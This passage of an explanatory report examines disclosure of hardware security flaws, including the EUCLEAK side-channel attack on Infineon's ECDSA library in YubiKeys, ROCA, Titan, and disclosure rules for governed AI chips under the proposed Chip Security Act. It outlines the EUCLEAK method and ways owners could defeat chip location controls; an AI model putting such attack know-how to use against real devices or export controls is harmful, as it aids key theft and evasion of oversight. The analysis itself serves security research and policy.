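Intel said publicly that MDS was of low to medium severity, that its own staff and partners had found it first, and that it was hard to exploit outside a laboratory. If Intel believed this, it could reasonably offer a smaller bounty, but it is harder to see why it would add a gift worth twice the bounty.

The researchers and Intel also disagreed about timing. Herbert Bos, another member of the group, told NRC that Intel would have liked to wait six months longer before the announcement. After it, the researchers agreed to stay silent about related problems that Intel's patches had not fixed. They published one of these, TSX Asynchronous Abort, on November 12, 2019, according to *MDS*, their website about the flaws. They said they had included it in their September 2018 report, but that Intel had overlooked their demonstration code.

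In *Much ado about RIDL* (2019), VUSec complained of "a new embargo and a new set of insufficient patches". Intel acknowledged that some data could still leak and promised further updates. Two more flaws became public in January 2020. The second embargo gave Intel time to improve the patches, but it had a drawback that the first did not, because from May to November, customers who had installed every update could easily have believed that they were protected.

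### Kigen and the eSIM chips

In July 2025 the Polish firm Security Explorations announced that it had broken an eUICC made by Kigen. An eUICC is the secure chip that stores eSIM profiles, which identify a device to a mobile network. The researchers extracted a private key from the chip, used it to download profiles in readable form from several operators, and showed that they could clone a subscriber's eSIM.

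Kigen paid Security Explorations $30,000, issued a patch and published an advisory. The two sides don't seem to have argued in public about the payment, as Intel and VUSec did, but they disagreed about the danger. Kigen rated the flaw as medium severity and said an attacker needed physical access to the chip and publicly known keys. Security Explorations replied that an attack over the mobile network might also be possible. The payment evidently didn't stop the researchers from disagreeing publicly, so customers could read both assessments.

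Security Explorations had a longer dispute with Oracle, which develops Java Card, the software platform used on this chip and many smartcards. In 2019 the firm reported weaknesses in Java Card, and Oracle responded that they did not affect products in use. The attack on Kigen's chip relied on a weakness of the same kind. A public dismissal can persuade customers that they have nothing to fix, even though it doesn't stop researchers from publishing. Oracle's response may have helped the problem persist for six more years.

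### Dependence without a threat

A researcher who hopes to work with a vendor again may delay or stay silent without being asked. Chip makers fund university projects, lend equipment and samples, and hire graduates who know how to attack chips. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) says that a vendor's consent removes most of the legal risk, but warns that the vendor may use the relationship to steer the research. For example, a vendor that supplies samples can offer an old model or ask to see the paper before submission.

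Funding doesn't always keep researchers silent. VUSec has listed Intel among its funders in later papers and has continued to publish flaws in Intel's processors. But VUSec is well known and has other sources of money, and its dispute with Intel was already public. A new laboratory with one industrial sponsor might choose to attack a chip other than its sponsor's without anyone noticing.

### What the law protects

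*A Researcher's Guide to Some Legal Risks of Security Research* (Park and Albert, 2024) treats anti-hacking, copyright and contract law as separate sources of risk. A rule that protects a researcher from one may not protect them from the others.

| Protection | What it allows | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| US copyright exemption, October 2024 to October 2027 | Bypassing digital locks on software for good-faith research, for instance on a device the researcher lawfully acquired | Distributing tools that bypass the locks; claims under other laws |
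| US Justice Department policy, since May 2022 | Tells federal prosecutors not to bring anti-hacking charges over good-faith research | State prosecutors and private lawsuits |
| US and EU trade secret laws, 2016 | Taking apart and testing a product the researcher lawfully has | Researchers who have agreed to keep the information secret; secrets from a tainted source |
| Belgian safe harbor, since 2023 | Testing a system without its owner's consent, if the researcher reports the flaw promptly and does no more than necessary | Publishing without the national cybersecurity center's consent |
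| Portuguese safe harbor, since December 2025 | Similar testing, with prompt reports to the owner and the authorities | Research for financial gain beyond normal professional pay |

The US copyright exemption matters for chips because manufacturers often encrypt or lock the firmware. It lasts three years at a time, so researchers and their supporters have to argue for its renewal. Even with the exemption, a researcher who publishes working attack code could face a claim that the code is a tool for breaking locks. The cryptographer Matthew Green and Andrew Huang, the hardware designer who wrote about open secure elements, challenged the underlying law as a violation of free speech, but a US appeals court rejected their challenge in 2024.

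The US Justice Department can change its charging policy without Congress's approval, and the policy gives defendants no rights they can enforce in court. The Supreme Court's 2021 *Van Buren* decision, which narrowed the main US anti-hacking law, is a more durable protection. The UK government committed in late 2025 to revise its own anti-hacking law.

Anti-hacking laws threaten people who test other people's systems more than those who break chips they own. *Research Threats*, an archive of such cases, describes how police posing as parcel carriers entered a German programmer's apartment in 2021 and took his computers after he had reported a company's data leak. Someone who buys a smartcard and attacks it on a workbench has usually not accessed anyone else's system, although that changes if the card's keys open a live payment or transport network.

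Under Belgium's publication condition, researchers may have to choose between keeping their legal protection and publishing their paper if a chip can't be fixed and the center keeps refusing permission.

None of these protections excuses a breach of contract. A government can promise not to prosecute, but a company with a signed non-disclosure agreement can still sue for damages or ask a court to stop publication. Pisaniello and colleagues report that Park and Thomas's interviewees named contract law as a risk more often than any other kind. The interviewees were mostly concerned about terms of service, but a chip researcher may also have accepted restrictions in return for a datasheet, a development kit, samples or a bounty. Trezor's engineers said that such an agreement stopped them from warning other customers about a flawed secure element.

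EU software law voids contract terms that forbid a lawful user to observe, study or test how a program works. This covers the program but not the chip's circuits, and it doesn't clearly allow the user to publish accompanying confidential documents.

Vendors could remove much of the risk. Pisaniello and colleagues suggest that companies pledge not to threaten good-faith researchers, which Tropic Square has already done for its own products. A pledge would be more useful if it also relaxed the vendor's non-disclosure agreements. Until vendors offer this, researchers are safest studying chips they can buy without signing anything, such as the RP2350, which IOActive chose.

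## What the public record shows and what it misses

If researchers mostly study chips they can buy without signing anything, the chips with published attacks are a skewed sample of the chips that someone can break. Most buyers have little other evidence of a chip's security, because the laboratories that attack chips for certification keep their results confidential. In 2024, Thomas Roche of NinjaLab published EUCLEAK, an attack on Infineon's cryptographic library. It is a good test of the public record because the flaw had been in highly certified chips for 14 years.

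### How NinjaLab found EUCLEAK

A security key is a small device that people use to log in to websites. It creates a separate pair of cryptographic keys for each account and keeps the private key in a secure element. At each login it uses the private key to sign a random challenge from the website, so anyone who extracts that key can make a working clone for that account. *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) describes extracting one from a YubiKey 5, a Yubico security key that contains Infineon's SLE78 chip.

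A YubiKey doesn't reveal its private keys or let the user choose them, so Roche couldn't use one to check his guesses about how the chip handled them. He looked for a product with a similar chip that he could program himself, and found the Feitian A22, a smartcard that was cheap and easy to buy. Public certification documents list the chip and library versions in both products. The versions weren't identical, but he assumed they were close enough.

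Security keys usually sign with a method called ECDSA. For each signature, the chip picks a new random number k and calculates

s = k⁻¹(h + rd) mod N

where d is the private key, h is a digest of the message, r is a number derived from k, and N is a fixed public number. The chip outputs r and s. Anyone who learns k for a single signature can therefore solve the equation for d.

Infineon's library calculated k⁻¹, the inverse of k modulo N, using the extended Euclidean algorithm, which works by repeated division. The number of divisions and the time each takes depend on the number being inverted. Roche saw in the chip's electromagnetic emissions that the inversion took longer for some signatures than for others, which surprised him because the step is so sensitive.

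To protect k, the library multiplied it by a random 32-bit number, called a mask, before the inversion, so the timing revealed information only about the masked value. But there are only about four billion 32-bit numbers, so a computer can try them all. The hard part was reconstructing the masked value from small differences in timing.

The Feitian card also helped with this because it could verify signatures as well as make them. Verification uses the same kind of inversion but involves no secrets, and Infineon had left the mask out, so Roche could study the calculation without its main protection.

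The project took two years, with long breaks. Roche found the leak early in 2022, but the attack he designed in 2023 couldn't recover a key, and he closed the project that summer. He reopened it in early 2024, worked out Infineon's unusual division method in full, and found further timing differences. The attack worked on the Feitian card in March and on a YubiKey in April. In an October talk, also called *EUCLEAK*, Roche (2024) reported that he had picked six suitable recordings out of 200 from the YubiKey, and that the attack succeeded on five.

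The basic equipment cost about €10,000, the top of ENISA's cheapest band. Roche used a more expensive oscilloscope for the YubiKey but is confident the cheaper one would have been enough. An attacker needs the YubiKey for a few minutes, plus the time to open its plastic case, and then up to a day of computing. For many accounts, the attacker also needs the owner's password.

Roche completed the attack only on these two products. He also found the same leak in another Infineon chip and strong signs of it in an Infineon TPM, and concluded that every Infineon security chip running the company's library was probably vulnerable. Infineon neither confirmed nor denied this.

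### What customers learned

On April 19, 2024, Roche told Infineon, Yubico, Feitian and the French and German cybersecurity agencies about the vulnerability and proposed to publish in early September. Yubico was already replacing Infineon's library with its own and released the new version in May. By late July, Infineon had a working patch, which made the mask as long as the numbers it protects. Infineon offered Roche a patched chip to test, but he declined because he couldn't properly check the fix without the source code, and left that to the evaluation laboratories. He published on September 3, 137 days after first reporting the vulnerability.

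The embargo gave Yubico time to start selling corrected keys, but nobody can update the firmware of the old ones. Yubico's *Security Advisory YSA-2024-03 Infineon ECDSA Private Key Recovery* (2024), published the same day as the paper, lists the affected versions and rates the flaw as moderate, at 4.9 out of 10. Yubico had no replacement program and advised customers to keep hold of their keys and promptly deregister any they lost. This is reasonable advice for most people, and Roche agrees that a vulnerable security key is still much safer than none. The advice is less helpful for a company that relies on attestation to check that its staff use genuine YubiKeys, because an attacker who extracts the attestation key from one YubiKey can make a fake that passes the check.

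Swissbit, another maker of security keys, also published a notice, *Security Advisory SB-2024-01* (2024). Customers of companies that published none had a harder time finding out whether the flaw affected them. German identity cards, for example, had used chips from the same Infineon family. BSI, which had certified many of these chips, told the technology news site heise online that the attack didn't work on German identity cards, passports or residence permits. According to heise online's *Yubikey cloning attack*, this was because none of them combined an Infineon chip with Infineon's library. The public record can therefore make a product look weaker or stronger than it is.

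BSI later told heise online that it had issued new certificates for three Infineon TPMs with corrected software and was still analyzing other products. In heise online's *EUCLEAK*, a BSI spokesperson said manufacturers would inform their own customers where necessary. Roche (2025) said in a conference talk, also titled *EUCLEAK*, that Infineon had still made no public statement by late March 2025. People with an Infineon chip in a door lock or car therefore depended on the product's manufacturer to inform them.

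### Old code under new certificates

In his 2025 talk, Roche listed the library versions he believed were vulnerable and the versions that replaced them. Readers can use this list to assess later certificates more critically.

In July 2025, BSI certified a family of Infineon smartcard chips at a high assurance level until July 2030. The certification report, BSI (2025), lets customers choose among four versions of the library that performs ECDSA. Three are on Roche's list of vulnerable versions, and the fourth is the corrected one. BSI doesn't mention EUCLEAK. It reports that no attack of the relevant strength succeeded, provided customers apply all the measures Infineon requires.

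This oversight occurred more than once. The previous certificate for these chips (BSI, 2024) listed the same four versions, and a certificate for a related family (BSI, 2024) covers the corrected version and two vulnerable ones.

There may be a good explanation. Infineon's manuals for the three older versions are dated August 16, 2024, about three weeks after the company had its patch and 18 days before Roche published. Infineon may have added instructions that prevent the attack, such as telling customers to add their own mask. The laboratory may also have scored the attack as too difficult to count against the certificate. The manuals and the scoring are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether either explanation is right. A buyer can't learn from a chip's valid certificate alone whether the finished product is vulnerable to EUCLEAK. The buyer also has to ask which library version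 the product runs and how its software uses that library.

### A partial reproduction

The security firm NCC Group tried, on request, to repeat the attack in late 2024. According to Kondziela (2025), *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks*, the team had two weeks and no time to order a commercial probe, so it made one from thin cable and a piece of scrap copper tube. The team recorded the inversions and could make out the features that leak the key, but ran out of time before it could improve the recordings and recover a key.

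In a web summary of the paper, Kondziela writes that the team replicated the attack. This overstates the result, since the purpose of the attack is to obtain the key. Still, the result is independent evidence that the signal exists and that a skilled team can capture it without special equipment. It also supports ENISA's distinction between identifying an attack and repeating it. Roche needed two years to find out what to measure, and because he published the answer, NCC Group was able to measure it in two weeks.

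### How 80 evaluations can miss a flaw

Roche estimates that the vulnerable code went through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations between 2010 and 2024, at the strongest level of vulnerability analysis or, for TPMs, the level below it. The public record isn't precise enough to show that laboratories looked for the flaw 80 times and failed to find it each time.

The laboratories may never have measured the inversion, since most research on ECDSA concentrates on the long multiplication before it. Or they may have seen the uneven timing and decided that the mask was enough. That decision would have been defensible, because Roche knew of no earlier side-channel attack on this form of the algorithm. He reached a similar point himself in 2023. An evaluator who found the leak but couldn't exploit it after three months of trying could have passed the chip in good faith.

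A laboratory may have found a working attack. If it scored the attack above the threshold, the flaw would have counted as a residual vulnerability and the chip would still have passed. Infineon could also have responded to a warning through its confidential instructions to customers. That response seems less likely, because Yubico's products were vulnerable and Infineon patched the library soon after Roche's report, but only people with access to the technical reports could rule it out.

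The number 80 also overstates how many fresh attempts there were. Many of these evaluations renewed an earlier certificate, and laboratories may reuse earlier results in a renewal. Suppose, for illustration, that each fresh look at the code had an independent 5% chance of exposing the flaw. The chance of missing it every time would be less than 2% (0.95⁸⁰) if all 80 evaluations had included a fresh look, but 77% if only five had.

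EUCLEAK is strong evidence that a high-level certificate doesn't rule out a practical attack, but much weaker evidence that the laboratories were careless.

### Titan and ROCA

NinjaLab had used the same approach three years earlier. *A Side Journey to Titan* (Lomne and Roche, 2021) showed that an attacker could clone Google's Titan security key by recording the electromagnetic emissions of its NXP chip while it signed. The attack required about ten hours with the key, then about six hours of computing. The chip belonged to an old family that had last received a certificate in 2015.

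ROCA, published in 2017, was a different kind of attack because it required no access to the chip. Matus Nemec and colleagues, most of them at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, studied RSA keys that smartcards had generated and noticed a pattern in those from Infineon's library. The library used a shortcut to generate secret prime numbers, which left far fewer possibilities than there should have been. An attacker could therefore calculate a private key from the public one, using an estimated $20,000 to $40,000 of rented computing for a common key length.

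The researchers told Infineon about the flaw in February 2017, and it became public in October. Yubico warned in *Infineon RSA Key Generation Issue* that the flaw affected TPMs in millions of computers, as well as cards and security tokens from several vendors. Estonia had to replace the keys on about 750,000 identity cards.

| | ROCA | Titan | EUCLEAK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 2017 | 2021 | 2024 |
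| Chip maker | Infineon | NXP | Infineon |
| Weak operation | Generating RSA keys | Signing with ECDSA | Signing with ECDSA |
| How researchers studied it | Collecting keys from cards | Practicing on a programmable card | Practicing on a programmable card |
| What an attacker needs | The public key and rented computers | The device for about ten hours | The device for a few minutes |

In all three cases, the flaw was in a cryptographic library that the chip maker supplied, and it spread to other companies' products through that library. All three chips had passed high-level evaluations. Outsiders found the flaws using ordinary cards, without design files or a focused ion beam machine.

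Two of the three results also came from one small firm. If Roche had not reopened his project in 2023, there might still be no public attack on the YubiKey 5. Published work on high-security chips depends heavily on a few people, so a few years without new results may mean only that they were working on something else.

### Certificates and later vulnerabilities

The *sec-certs* researchers, who include two members of the ROCA team, looked for patterns across the whole Common Criteria system. Their software extracted information from tens of thousands of certification documents and matched certified products with known flaws in the main US vulnerability database. They found that some security requirements in certificates were associated with fewer and less severe flaws. In a companion study of 5,394 certificates, *Chain of Trust* (2024), several of the same researchers identified about a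 dozen certified components on which at least 10% of all certified products rely.

The first finding is mildly encouraging for certification, but it doesn't prove that stricter requirements make products safer. Products with strict requirements are often harder to obtain and test, so they may have fewer known flaws because fewer outsiders have looked. The second finding explains why a flaw like ROCA or EUCLEAK matters so much. A single mistake in a shared component can affect hundreds of certificates, so the certificates are not independent evidence.

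The matching method suits software better than secure chips. It can find only flaws that have an entry in the database, and Intel issued none for TEE.fail. EUCLEAK has an entry, CVE-2024-45678, as heise online reported, but it describes Yubico's products, with only a note that other users of Infineon's library may be affected. A program searching for Infineon's chips by name could easily miss it. A low count of known flaws in certified smartcard chips is therefore hard to interpret.

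### Which attacks become public

An attack becomes public only if someone obtains the chip, tries to break it, succeeds and publishes. Each step excludes some kinds of chip more often than others.

The public record overrepresents chips that anyone can buy. Roche ordered his smartcard from an online reseller and the Infineon TPM from an electronics distributor. He notes that small independent firms find it complicated to attack critical government products, even for a demonstration. He thinks some recent electronic passports might be vulnerable, but he hadn't tested any when he published.

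Older designs are also overrepresented, because an attack can take years to develop, and by the time the attack works the chip is no longer new. Infineon's SLE78 family, which dates from around 2010, has 90-nanometer features, while 40 nanometers was the most common size for smartcards when Roche wrote. Smaller features can make some physical attacks harder. But EUCLEAK came from the software library, which Infineon carried over to newer chips, so age alone is a poor reason to trust or distrust a chip.

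Cheap attacks are more common in the literature than expensive ones because more people can afford to try them. A university group with an oscilloscope can test a dozen cards, but it may get only a few days on a focused ion beam machine. The shortage of published invasive attacks on current smartcard chips may therefore reflect researchers' budgets as much as the strength of the chips.

Researchers also prefer well-known targets. SC Media reports that Yubico says it has sold more than 22 million keys. An attack on a YubiKey makes the news, while an equally good attack on an unnamed chip in a building pass might get only one conference talk.

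Other results rarely become public, which makes chips look more secure than they are. Evaluation laboratories can't publish what they find for clients. Intelligence agencies have good reasons to keep a working attack secret, and so do criminals, unless they sell it.

Failed attacks are also missing, which distorts the record in the opposite direction. Suppose 20 teams each spend a year on a different chip and five succeed. The public sees five papers about broken chips and may conclude that every chip breaks when an expert tries. Buyers of the other 15 chips never hear that their chips survived a year of expert attention. Academic venues have little interest in a paper about a chip that nobody broke, and the team may not want to advertise the failure.

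The two distortions don't simply cancel out. A published attack with a working demonstration is solid evidence about the tested version of a chip, however the researchers chose it. It is harder to draw conclusions about a chip with no public attack.

### What silence is worth

The value of silence depends on how likely an attack would be to become public if the chip could be broken. Let p be the estimate, before looking at the literature, that a chip is breakable. This has to refer to a particular attacker, for example a skilled team with a year and $1 million. Let q be the chance that a breakable chip would have led to a publication by now. If nobody publishes a successful attack on an unbreakable chip, Bayes' rule gives the chance that the chip is breakable despite the silence:

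p(1 − q) / (1 − pq)

Suppose p is 50%. If q is 20%, a clean public record lowers the estimate only to 44%, which is almost no reassurance. If q is 80%, the same record lowers it to 17%, which is quite reassuring.

| Estimate before looking | After silence, if q is 20% | After silence, if q is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 21% | 6% |
| 50% | 44% | 17% |
| 90% | 88% | 64% |

All these inputs are illustrative, because nobody has measured q for any kind of chip. But q is the product of the chances that someone tries, succeeds and publishes, so considering each chance separately helps in judging whether q is high or low.

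A chip like the RP2350 is close to the 80% case because it is cheap, its documentation is public, and its maker offered a prize and let the winners publish. If 95% of such chips attract a serious attempt, 90% of attempts on a breakable chip succeed, and researchers publish 95% of successes, q is about 81%. This estimate applies only to the classes of attack that people have tried, so the RP2350's record is little evidence about an attack that requires a machine none of the entrants had.

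A chip that the maker sells only to a few approved customers under an NDA belongs near the 20% case or below it. If half of such chips attract a serious attempt from someone outside the certification system, half of the attempts on a breakable chip succeed, and researchers can publish 80% of the successes, then q is 20%. Even 20% may be too high for a chip in military equipment or one that leaves the factory only inside an expensive server.

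Certified smartcard chips are probably somewhere in between, and their age matters. EUCLEAK took 14 years to become public. If flaws of this kind become public at an average rate of one in 14 years, q is about 19% after three years on the market and 63% after 14. Starting from 50%, the absence of a published flaw would lower the estimate to 45% after three years and 27% after 14. One case is a very weak basis for a rate, and this rate is probably too high because it leaves out flaws that nobody has published. The calculation still suggests that a clean record is weak evidence about a new chip, and most buyers have to choose when the chip is new.

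The lack of a published break would be stronger evidence that a chip is secure if researchers also reported their failed attacks. Suppose a team that has a 60% chance of breaking a chip if it is breakable spends a year on it and reports failure. That would lower a 50% estimate that the chip is breakable to 29%. Silence alone would lower it only to 44% if a breakable chip had a 20% chance of having a published break. The team would need to describe which attacks it tried, how long it spent and what equipment it used, so that readers could judge whether the 60% was reasonable.

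## Disclosure rules for governed AI chips

A governed AI chip has built-in functions that report on or limit its use for a regulator or treaty partner. The US Congress may soon require exporters to show where AI chips for data centers end up. These chips are usually new, expensive and hard for outsiders to obtain, so the lack of publicly reported flaws is weak evidence that they are secure. If a researcher finds a way to defeat a governed chip's built-in functions, the usual disclosure rules are a poor guide because they assume that the chip's owner wants the flaw fixed.

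### What the chips would do

| Function | How it would work | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Verifying location | The chip answers timed signals from servers at known places | Nvidia has software that estimates location and plans to require it of some foreign customers |
| Reporting use | The chip signs records of how much computing it did, or what it ran | Proposed; existing software mainly reports on the hardware's condition |
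| Requiring licenses | The chip slows down or stops unless it receives a fresh, signed permission | Proposed for AI chips |

Location checks of this kind rely on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. Light can travel 150 km and back in one millisecond, so a chip that replies within a millisecond must be within 150 km. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem nearer. Signals travel about a third slower in optical fiber, and network equipment adds delays, so real estimates are less precise. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

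However, the timing shows only where the key is. An owner who extracts the key could leave it on a cheap device in an approved data center and ship the chip to another country. The TEE.fail attack similarly passed off a GPU in one computer as part of another.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is the closest thing to such a system in use. A program on the server sends operating data to Nvidia's cloud service. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) explains that the service uses these data and communication delays to assess whether GPUs are where they should be. In December 2025, Nvidia presented the software as an optional tool for customers to monitor their machines' health. Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) reports that on November 30, 2026, the company announced it would require "neoclouds" (newer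 firms that rent out GPUs) outside the US to use it. Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement, but the tool already covers about 100,000 GPUs.

The software's strength depends on the chip. Nvidia says its two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, can prove cryptographically that they are genuine and that nobody has altered their configuration. The older Hopper chips send operating data without this proof, so a dishonest operator could presumably falsify the data much more easily.

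Researchers have proposed stronger controls. In a 2024 RAND Corporation working paper, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues examined two. One was a license that the chip checks offline. The other would let a chip exchange data at high speed only with a fixed set of other chips, so that a buyer couldn't combine many small groups into a supercomputer. The same year, Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argued that AI chips already have many of the functions such controls need. They thought these functions would have to be much more secure to withstand an owner determined to defeat them.

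In 2025, James Petrie and colleagues proposed flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs. A separate processor would monitor the AI chip and enforce agreed rules, and a tamper-resistant enclosure would protect both. The parties could update the rules, and the design would be open source so that rival states could inspect it.

All these proposals depend on a level of physical security that nobody has yet demonstrated on an AI chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) argues that such mechanisms work only if their components resist attack, and calls for more research on protecting them. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists some of the open questions, including how to combine tamper protection with the performance that buyers expect and how secure the trusted execution environments on AI chips are. TEE.fail, published a year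 later, is partial evidence that the security of these environments is weak.

### The Chip Security Act

The US Chip Security Act, first introduced in May 2025, is the proposal closest to becoming law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 on March 26, 2026, according to American Compass, a think tank that supports it. Congressional leaders then agreed to attach it to the annual defense bill. Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval they needed on December 3 (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). As of December 4, Congress had not released the combined text or voted on it. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), one advocate gave at least a couple of the pending chip measures up to a 65% chance of passing.

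*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), offered to the House in June, would give the Commerce Department a year to require that exported AI chips have a "chip security mechanism" that can show whether someone has illegally diverted them. The mechanism doesn't have to be in the chip. Commerce could accept regular audits, statements from a trusted company that no chips are missing, or timed signals to a server. The amendment doesn't direct Commerce to require a kill switch or any change to the hardware. It is weaker in this respect than the version that the House Rules Committee (2025) received the previous August, which called for a mechanism that permits location verification.

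The chip industry has sent mixed messages about whether tracking is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the Act, said Nvidia's staff had told him they could do the tracking, though never in writing.

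The June text would require Commerce, within two years, to examine how easily owners could tamper with the stronger mechanisms it was considering, and to estimate what it would cost to defeat them at scale. That estimate would be very useful, because a control that costs $100 per chip to defeat offers much less protection than one that costs $20,000. Commerce would also have to consult academics and hardware security experts. But the text doesn't require red-teaming, in which hired experts try to break a system, or include a bug bounty. It also doesn't specify whom a researcher should tell about a flaw, or when anyone may publish it.

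Huizenga's amendment would let Commerce require reports when a mechanism can't confirm that a chip is where it should be, including when there is evidence of tampering. This covers incidents involving particular chips, but it doesn't clearly cover a design flaw that a university has demonstrated on one chip and nobody is known to have exploited. The amendment also makes no exception for research, so a data center that lends a chip to a university laboratory abroad might have to report the laboratory's work as attempted tampering.

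None of the three technical proposals appears to set a disclosure rule. The RAND and CNAS papers concentrate on what the controls could do and how to build them. FlexHEG's open design would allow public testing, but the proposal leaves open what should happen when a tester finds a vulnerability.

### The backdoor dispute

On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip designed to comply with US export limits on China. The agency cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions and claims by unnamed US experts that the technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. The US government had agreed only weeks earlier to let Nvidia resume H20 sales.

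Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. A few days later, its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in a blog post that they also had no kill switches or spyware, and argued that building in such features would help hackers and hostile governments. China's agency published no technical evidence for its suspicion, but Nvidia couldn't easily disprove it because outsiders can't inspect the full design of an H20.

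By December 2025 Nvidia had built its location software. Nvidia stressed that installation would be optional for customers and told CNBC, in a statement carried by Vietnam Star, "There is no kill switch". The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* cites software experts who told Reuters that location checks need not weaken a chip's security. This is plausible for a program that the owner installs and can examine, but less plausible for a function hidden in the chip's firmware, because the owner has to trust the vendor's account of what it does.

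The dispute affects disclosure because the two governments would describe the same discovery in opposite ways. If a researcher found an undocumented function that reported a chip's location, Beijing would call it a backdoor that the public needed to know about, while Washington might see publication as sabotage of a useful control. If the control were declared and its design were public, both sides could at least agree on what counts as a flaw.

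### Why ordinary disclosure fits badly

| | Bank card | Governed AI chip |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the chip | Cardholder | Data center operator |
| Who may want to break it | Thief | The operator or its government |
| Who relies on its security | Bank and cardholder | An enforcing government or treaty partner |
| Who can apply a remedy | Bank | The operator, who may prefer the flaw |
| Who gains from a published method | Thief, for as long as the card is in use | The operator, for as long as the chip is useful |

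Owners of game consoles and printers also break chips in their own devices. But the company that relies on those chips designs the device and often hears about a flaw early, as Nintendo did. A government that relies on a governed AI chip may have no contract with the chip maker and may not be among those usually told about flaws. The chip maker also has a reason to delay telling the government, which might respond by stopping exports.

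The Clipper chip is an old precedent. The US government proposed it in 1993 to encrypt telephone calls while keeping a copy of each chip's key for the authorities. Before a call, the chip had to send a block of data that would let investigators find the right key. Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories showed in 1994 that only a 16-bit checksum protected this block. A user could try random blocks until one passed, which took less than an hour on average with the prototype he tested, and then use the encryption without letting investigators find the key. The flaw harmed only the government, and any user who wanted privacy had a reason to exploit it.

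A fixable flaw remains a problem if the chip's owner refuses the patch. A regulator could require the latest firmware and treat reports from older versions as invalid, or withhold new licenses until the owner installs it. Both are good responses to most firmware flaws, but they fail if the flaw lets an owner fake the firmware version, as the secret extracted from AMD's EPYC Milan processors probably does.

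Attacks that require physical access, which vendors often treat as out of scope, are a threat to governed AI chips because the operator has the chips for years and can pay specialists. Suppose an attack needs $100,000 of equipment, plus $500 of labor per chip. An owner with 1,000 chips would pay $600 per chip, which is small compared with an AI chip's price of tens of thousands of dollars.

Secrecy is also unusually harmful, because a government that hears of a flaw can send inspectors, seal server racks or stop approving exports within days. If nobody tells it, it may keep accepting false reports and cut back on inspections because the reports look good, which can leave it worse off than if the chips had no controls.

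### One flaw under five rules

Suppose a European university buys a server with governed chips and, after a year's work, finds a mistake in the startup code that no update can fix. The mistake lets an owner run altered control software that still signs its reports as genuine. The vendor has exported 100,000 of the chips, 1,000 to each of 100 data centers. It exports another 5,000 a month and needs nine months to correct the design. An owner who reads the university's paper would need 30 days to build the attack and start moving chips. The enforcing government can inspect ten data centers a week, so inspecting all 100 takes 70 days. These figures are invented.

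| Rule | Who knows on day 1 | Who knows on day 90 | Best use of the warning | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor first, with a 90-day embargo | Vendor | Everyone | Start the redesign | The government relies on a broken control for three months |
| Closed group of evaluators | Vendor, approved laboratories, certification body | The same group | Check related chips | Someone outside the group finds the flaw |
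| Enforcing government only | One government | That government and anyone it tells | Inspect and stop exports | The government conceals or exploits the flaw |
| Equal notice to treaty parties | Every member government | The same governments, and anyone they tell | Joint inspections | A cheating party learns the method |
| Open design, public testing | Everyone, if testers find it before export | Everyone | Correct the design before export | Testers miss the flaw |

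Under vendor-first disclosure, the vendor would export about 15,000 more flawed chips during the embargo unless it stopped sales voluntarily. If it also kept the flaw from the government, inspectors could start only on the day of publication. By the time the first owners were ready to move chips, inspectors would have visited about 43 data centers, leaving 57 unchecked. If the vendor told the government on day one, inspectors would finish visiting all the data centers on day 70, almost three weeks before publication. A 90-day embargo could therefore work quite well, but only if the vendor tells the government at once.

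One visit to each data center isn't enough, since an owner can move chips after the inspectors leave. The government would need seals, cameras or repeat visits. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, disclaims any legal experience but sensibly objects to the Act's "periodic" audits because owners who know when inspectors are coming can hide the evidence. Visits should therefore be random or at very short notice.

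A rule that limits disclosure to a closed group would resemble confidentiality under the EUCC. Laboratories could check whether other chips have the same mistake, and most smugglers would not learn the method. But the flaw is permanent, so the group would have to keep the secret until owners retire the chips. If others find such flaws at a rate of 0.1 a year, the chance that someone finds one within five years is 39%. At a rate of 1 a year, it is over 99%. A government that wants to evade the controls may have thousands of chips to experiment on and no reason to report what it finds.

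The group might not notice that the vulnerability had leaked, because the false reports would look normal. The group could reduce the harm by telling the enforcing government that the control has failed, without explaining how. Certification bodies already pass information to national authorities in roughly this way.

If only the enforcing government learns of a flaw, it could begin unannounced inspections immediately and stop approving exports. It could also keep the flaw for its own use, particularly if the flaw exposed the data of foreign companies that run the chips. The US has a formal process for deciding whether to disclose flaws its agencies know about, but the public rarely learns the outcome of a particular case.

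A government that had persuaded its allies to accept chip controls would also be tempted to say nothing about a flaw, because admitting that the controls no longer worked would be politically embarrassing. If it didn't tell the vendor either, the vendor would keep exporting 5,000 flawed chips a month and wouldn't start on a corrected design.

No treaty based on governed AI chips exists yet, but several of the technical proposals are meant to make one possible. It would be important to the treaty's members that they were all told about flaws at the same time. A state that learned its rivals had known about a flaw for six months would reasonably suspect them of exploiting it, and might leave the treaty.

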